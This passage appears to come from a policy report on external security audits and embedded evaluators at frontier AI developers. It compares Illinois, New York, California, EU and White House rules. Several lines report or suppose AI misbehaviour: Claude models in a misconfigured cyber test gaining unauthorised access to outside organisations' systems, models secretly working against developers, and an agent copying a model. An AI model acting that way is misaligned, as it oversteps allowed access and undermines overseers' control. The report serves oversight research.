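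Anthropic had overlooked that route too. The Next Web reports that the contractors gained access through the company's human feedback platforms, where outside workers judge the model's answers. Anthropic now writes that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". An outside reviewer who started from that report would probably also have missed the platforms. A reviewer who asked for a list of every outside firm that could access an unreleased model would have been more likely to find them, but might still have missed the flaw in them.

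RUSI's matrix fits this case only in part. The row for queries mentions leaked or improperly shared tester credentials, which fits the early reports well. But the matrix marks credential compromise as not applicable in the row for the tools and connections around a model, even though that row explicitly includes API credentials. Elsewhere in the report, Hurel and colleagues list credential compromise as a risk of that kind of access. An auditor who used the matrix as a checklist could skip the item that the contractors obtained.

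### When one testing firm works for several developers

*AI Security Priorities* has three employees of the security firm Irregular among its authors. Irregular was involved in 2026 incidents at more than one developer. The incidents arose in capability tests, not in audits of how the developers protect their weights, but they show how one supplier's error can affect several competitors at once.

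Errors of this kind can be as simple as a misconfigured test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by a single partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One incident dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of relevant records.

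Anthropic had been strengthening its own defences since early April, and had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It concedes that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially outside ones. It had largely relied on the test environment being configured correctly, with no second layer of defence if it wasn't.

A shared security auditor could spread an error in the same way. Suppose the auditor writes a program that collects lists of permissions but mistakenly saves them in a public folder. If the auditor runs it at five developers, all five lists become public. This could happen without the intruder assumed in the shared-breach calculation for auditors' notes.

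### What an auditor should have to prove

After the incidents, Anthropic asked outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate their test environments, check the isolation before each evaluation, and monitor the model while it runs. These practices are meant to contain the model. They do not include screening the testers' staff or examining the testers' security, both of which Hurel and colleagues recommend before or during access.

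A security auditor would screen employees by checking their identities, past employment and financial ties to competitors before any of them sees a network plan. Screening cannot reveal how someone will respond to a bribe or threat, so the auditor should also limit what each employee can read. Screening takes time as well as money, because a small firm with one suitable specialist has to postpone the audit until that person's checks are complete.

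Time limits take less work. The developer can issue accounts that expire automatically on the last day of the audit, and the auditor can keep a list of accounts, badges and borrowed laptops to hand back. Expiry would also have shortened a leak like the one in April, unless the contractors could have used the same flaw to get a new key. The auditor's notes also need a deadline for deletion. If the developer keeps the evidence for rechecks, the auditor can destroy its own copies and keep only the hashes needed to detect tampering.

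The auditor should also pass a security audit. Hurel and colleagues propose a mandatory security assessment of testers before they get access. For an auditor, the assessment could focus on the few systems that hold its findings about clients, and test them against the class of attacker that the clients' defences are meant to stop. The second reviewer has to see how the auditor stores its files but does not need to read them, so the chain of reviewers can end there without giving another firm the developers' secrets.

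These requirements burden small auditors most because many of the costs are fixed. There appear to be no public figures for these costs, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a yearly outside audit, a secure room, separate computers and a part-time security manager together cost an auditor $200,000 a year, and that each client pays $400,000, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for the lowest assurance level. An auditor with two clients would spend $200,000 of its $800,000 income, or 25 percent, on its own security, while one with 20 clients would spend 2.5 percent.

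Small firms might then leave the market, which already has few qualified auditors. Developers could reduce the cost by accepting one common assessment of each auditor, so that auditors don't have to pass a different one for each client. They could also provide the secure room and computers. This would help small auditors, but it would let the developer watch what an auditor reads and prepare explanations for faults before the auditor finds them. An independent body could lend the equipment instead. It could also set the security requirements, since a developer that writes its own could make them too expensive for an auditor it wants to avoid.

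## Laws and pledges that call for outside audits of AI developers

An AI developer in the United States can currently refuse an outside audit of its security. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. New York, California and the European Union have rules on protecting model weights but mostly leave outside checks up to the developer. In September 2026, six companies promised at the White House to use outside auditors.

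Several of these rules rely on a "framework", a document in which the developer describes how it manages the most serious risks from its models.

| Instrument | Does it cover the security of weights? | Is an outside audit required? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who reads the report? | What follows from a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, unreleased weights | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The developer | The developer in full, the state and the public with redactions | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the developer broke its framework |
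| New York RAISE Act | Yes, unreleased weights | No | The developer, if it wants one | No set reader; the public sees the framework | The same fines for breaking the framework |
| California SB 53 | Yes, unreleased weights | No | The developer, if it wants one | No set reader; the public sees the framework | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the framework |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not specifically | No | The developer, with a state list to help it | No set reader | Nothing automatic, though a court may consider the audit |
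| EU code of practice | Yes, with specific measures | No yearly audit, though the code includes outside reviews | The developer | The EU's AI Office gets the developer's account of its security | Possible fines under the EU's AI Act |
| White House accord | Not mentioned | Promised, with no legal force | The developer | A committee of the developer's board | The committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

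### What Illinois requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's yearly audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Lawmakers had amended it to address concerns from Anthropic and others. According to The X Radio, the changes clarified who could act as an auditor and how to protect proprietary information, and moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

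The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with a dangerous model but little revenue doesn't need an audit, although its weights may be just as useful to a thief.

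From January 2028, each large developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer stops insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework.

The developer therefore writes much of the standard that the auditor applies. Suppose one company's framework allows at most 40 employees to use the interface to the weights, and the auditor finds 55. The company has broken its framework and could face a fine. A competitor that promises only "appropriate access controls" could give 400 people access and pass. A cautious lawyer would advise the first company to remove the number, which it could do by publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days. The auditor could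 still report the earlier breach.

The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. A developer would risk breaking this rule if it claimed it could stop foreign intelligence services when it knew it couldn't. But the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it doesn't require developers to say which attackers their defences should stop. An SL3 audit would be stricter because RAND has already chosen the attacker and the controls.

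The act does not define "unreleased", so it is also unclear which weights count. The natural reading includes any weights that the public cannot download, such as Claude's. A narrower reading would cover only models that the company has not yet put on sale. This would exclude the weights of every closed model now in use, which a thief might want just as much.

### Who the Illinois auditor is and what the auditor sees

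Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer therefore cannot pay a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor still depends on the developer for next year's contract. Illinois has adopted none of the measures tested in Gujarat. The act does not define "financial interest", so a firm that sells consulting to the developer might still qualify as its auditor.

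The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models". The act does not require expertise in computer security. A firm could therefore win the contract with excellent model testers but nobody who has investigated a break-in, and it might give the clause on weights less attention than the others.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. To protect its secrets, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read the material on its premises. These precautions fit RUSI's advice on outside access. The act does not mention interviews or tests on live systems. An auditor could argue that a list of permissions is necessary material, but it would be harder to argue that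 the phrase covers an unannounced test that tries to move a decoy file off the servers.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess internal controls and explain the method. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but has to describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can.

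The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general also get the redacted copy. The act exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected the state to have some, but it does not clearly require developers to provide them. It makes sense to hide unrepaired faults from the public, but hiding them from the officials who enforce the law is harder to justify, because the developer would be deciding which of its failures the attorney general can read about.

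### Penalties, and the thefts nobody has to report

Only the attorney general can seek fines, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer is liable if it breaks its framework, fails to publish a required document or skips the audit, but a bad audit alone is not an offence.

A $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost roughly the same amount, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it saved. The publicity would probably worry the developer more than the fine, especially if it sells to banks or governments.

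Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours. The act's clause on weights counts unauthorised access or theft as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a company discovered that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model, that clause would not require it to report the theft until someone was hurt or killed as a result, when a warning would be less useful to the authorities. New York's law uses the same wording.

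### New York and California

Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026. The act has the same thresholds as Illinois and the same clause on unreleased weights. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, a phrase that Illinois left out. One of the topics is the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but the act does not require an independent audit.

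New York has a more experienced regulator. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade and now has broad power to write and enforce rules under the RAISE Act. The department might use that power to require more specific promises about weights. If developers then publish one framework for all the states, as seems likely, the Illinois auditor would check the more specific promises that New York required.

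According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the New York amendments were meant to bring the law closer to California's SB 53. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers unreleased weights. Neither state has an equivalent of the Illinois audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

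California has instead started to decide who is fit to be an auditor. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending an organisation, which must take account of lapses in the organisation's own cybersecurity. Illinois has no such rule, although its auditors will hold notes that would be useful to a thief.

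AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the country (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). But the law states that no developer has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. The main benefit of an audit to a developer would be that it counts as relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system, though it does not settle the case.

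The first Illinois audits may begin before California has approved any organisation to carry them out. Illinois developers will need auditors during 2028, but California may not publish its criteria until the start of that year.

The federal government could also challenge the Illinois law. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a Trump executive order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and that the New York and California laws could be targets. The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois copied much of their structure, so its law probably faces the same risk, and opponents could cite the audit as an added cost. The Illinois law would let a developer follow a federal rule instead if that rule imposed equivalent audits and incident reports.

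### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains more detail about protecting weights than any of the American state laws. A company that signs its safety and security chapter has to name the attackers its defences are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code lists security measures, such as a register of every device and location that stores the weights, but the company can use others that achieve the same objective. These duties last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, which avoids the doubt over the word "unreleased" in the Illinois law.

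The code's measures include independent outside security reviews, but it does not establish a yearly audit or a public body to assign the reviewers. The developer describes its defences to the European Commission's AI Office. Officials there can ask for more information, but without an outside examiner they have to start from the company's own account.

Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to protect it adequately, whether or not the developer signs. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $300 million, which is 100 times the largest single fine under the Illinois law, though Illinois places a stronger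 duty on developers to allow outside audits.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists them as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The companies promised four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

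The accord does not mention protecting weights. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, in the conservative outlet The Western Journal, quotes most of its wording. The accord lists "cybersecurity" among the areas in which companies should monitor what their models can do. The companies also promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An auditor could confirm that all of these controls work without checking who can copy the model.

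Under the accord, the government will not appoint the auditor, and Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it does not set a common testing method. The signatories said they would meet regularly to agree on standards, and that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later. The accord has no penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that it also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the group will coordinate federal policy and report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by around the start of February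 2027. As of early December 2026, the signatories do not appear to have published a shared audit standard. The clearest step so far towards carrying out the accord is a set of agreements that OpenAI signed in November.

### The evaluators at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within a company for weeks or months, using some of its internal systems. In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in such evaluators and give them about as much access as its employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the pledge.

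OpenAI had already tried a small version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used company devices that "never left the premises", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive details from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose those details on their own. The same article says AI companies fear that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and that companies avoid using a competitor's financial auditor for the same reason.

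On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table summarises the work described in the company's terms, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
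| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards | The two sides have not agreed on the scope of a second study, of monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

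ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that this work supports its commitments under the accord. OpenAI controls much of what the evaluators can learn. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has selected. The company may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because of technical difficulties, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information was unfavourable.

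Apollo will publish its own conclusions and can explain how any redactions weaken them. But if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo's researchers something important, they cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, they may say so, which would tell readers that something is missing but not what it concerns.

The blogger behind thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access falls far short of an employee's, since they cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the terms make it easy for the company to keep things hidden. They may resent their dismissal, but they had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack and know how the company deals with outside reviewers. OpenAI says it wrote the terms with input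 from the evaluators, that it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has not yet agreed on norms.

### Accenture and the open letter

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys models. This access is broader than any of the published scopes at OpenAI.

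Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. An Accenture team that found a serious fault at Anthropic could damage a product line that its colleagues are trying to sell.

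Accenture has far more staff than the non-profits and, like the largest audit firms in Zhao's study, a reputation to protect. But reputation restrains an evaluator only if outsiders can find out when it has done a review badly, and Anthropic has said that nobody has yet settled the standards for what evaluators may report.

Tom's Guide includes no direct reply from Anthropic or OpenAI to the letter. It reports that Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, which would partly address the objection. METR already assesses some Anthropic models without payment, but Anthropic could still review and edit the public summary of METR's work on Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text.

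If Anthropic wanted Accenture as its Illinois auditor in 2028, someone would have to decide whether their joint business group gives either company a "financial interest" in the other. The test in the evaluators' letter is clearer because significant business between the two companies would disqualify Accenture.

### Does anyone check the protection of weights?

None of the published scopes includes a review of how a developer protects its weights from theft. Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are studying how OpenAI's models behave, how the company tests them and whether it can detect misbehaviour. METR's work on monitoring could help protect against an AI agent inside the company that tries to copy a model, but it would not show whether an engineer could copy one.

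Accenture has broader access, so by watching a training run and talking to the people in charge of it, its team might notice that too many of them can read the weight files. But Anthropic has not said that Accenture will look for this, and a team assigned to study safety practices may not include a network security specialist.

The evaluators also give a security auditor more to check, because OpenAI is letting some of them use unreleased models and training checkpoints. The agreement might let them study a checkpoint on OpenAI's machines without being able to copy it. An auditor would need to confirm that they can't copy it and that OpenAI closes their accounts when the pilots end.

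According to thezvi, none of the four projects tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An Illinois auditor's main task is to check this, including whether the company does what it has written about protecting its model weights.
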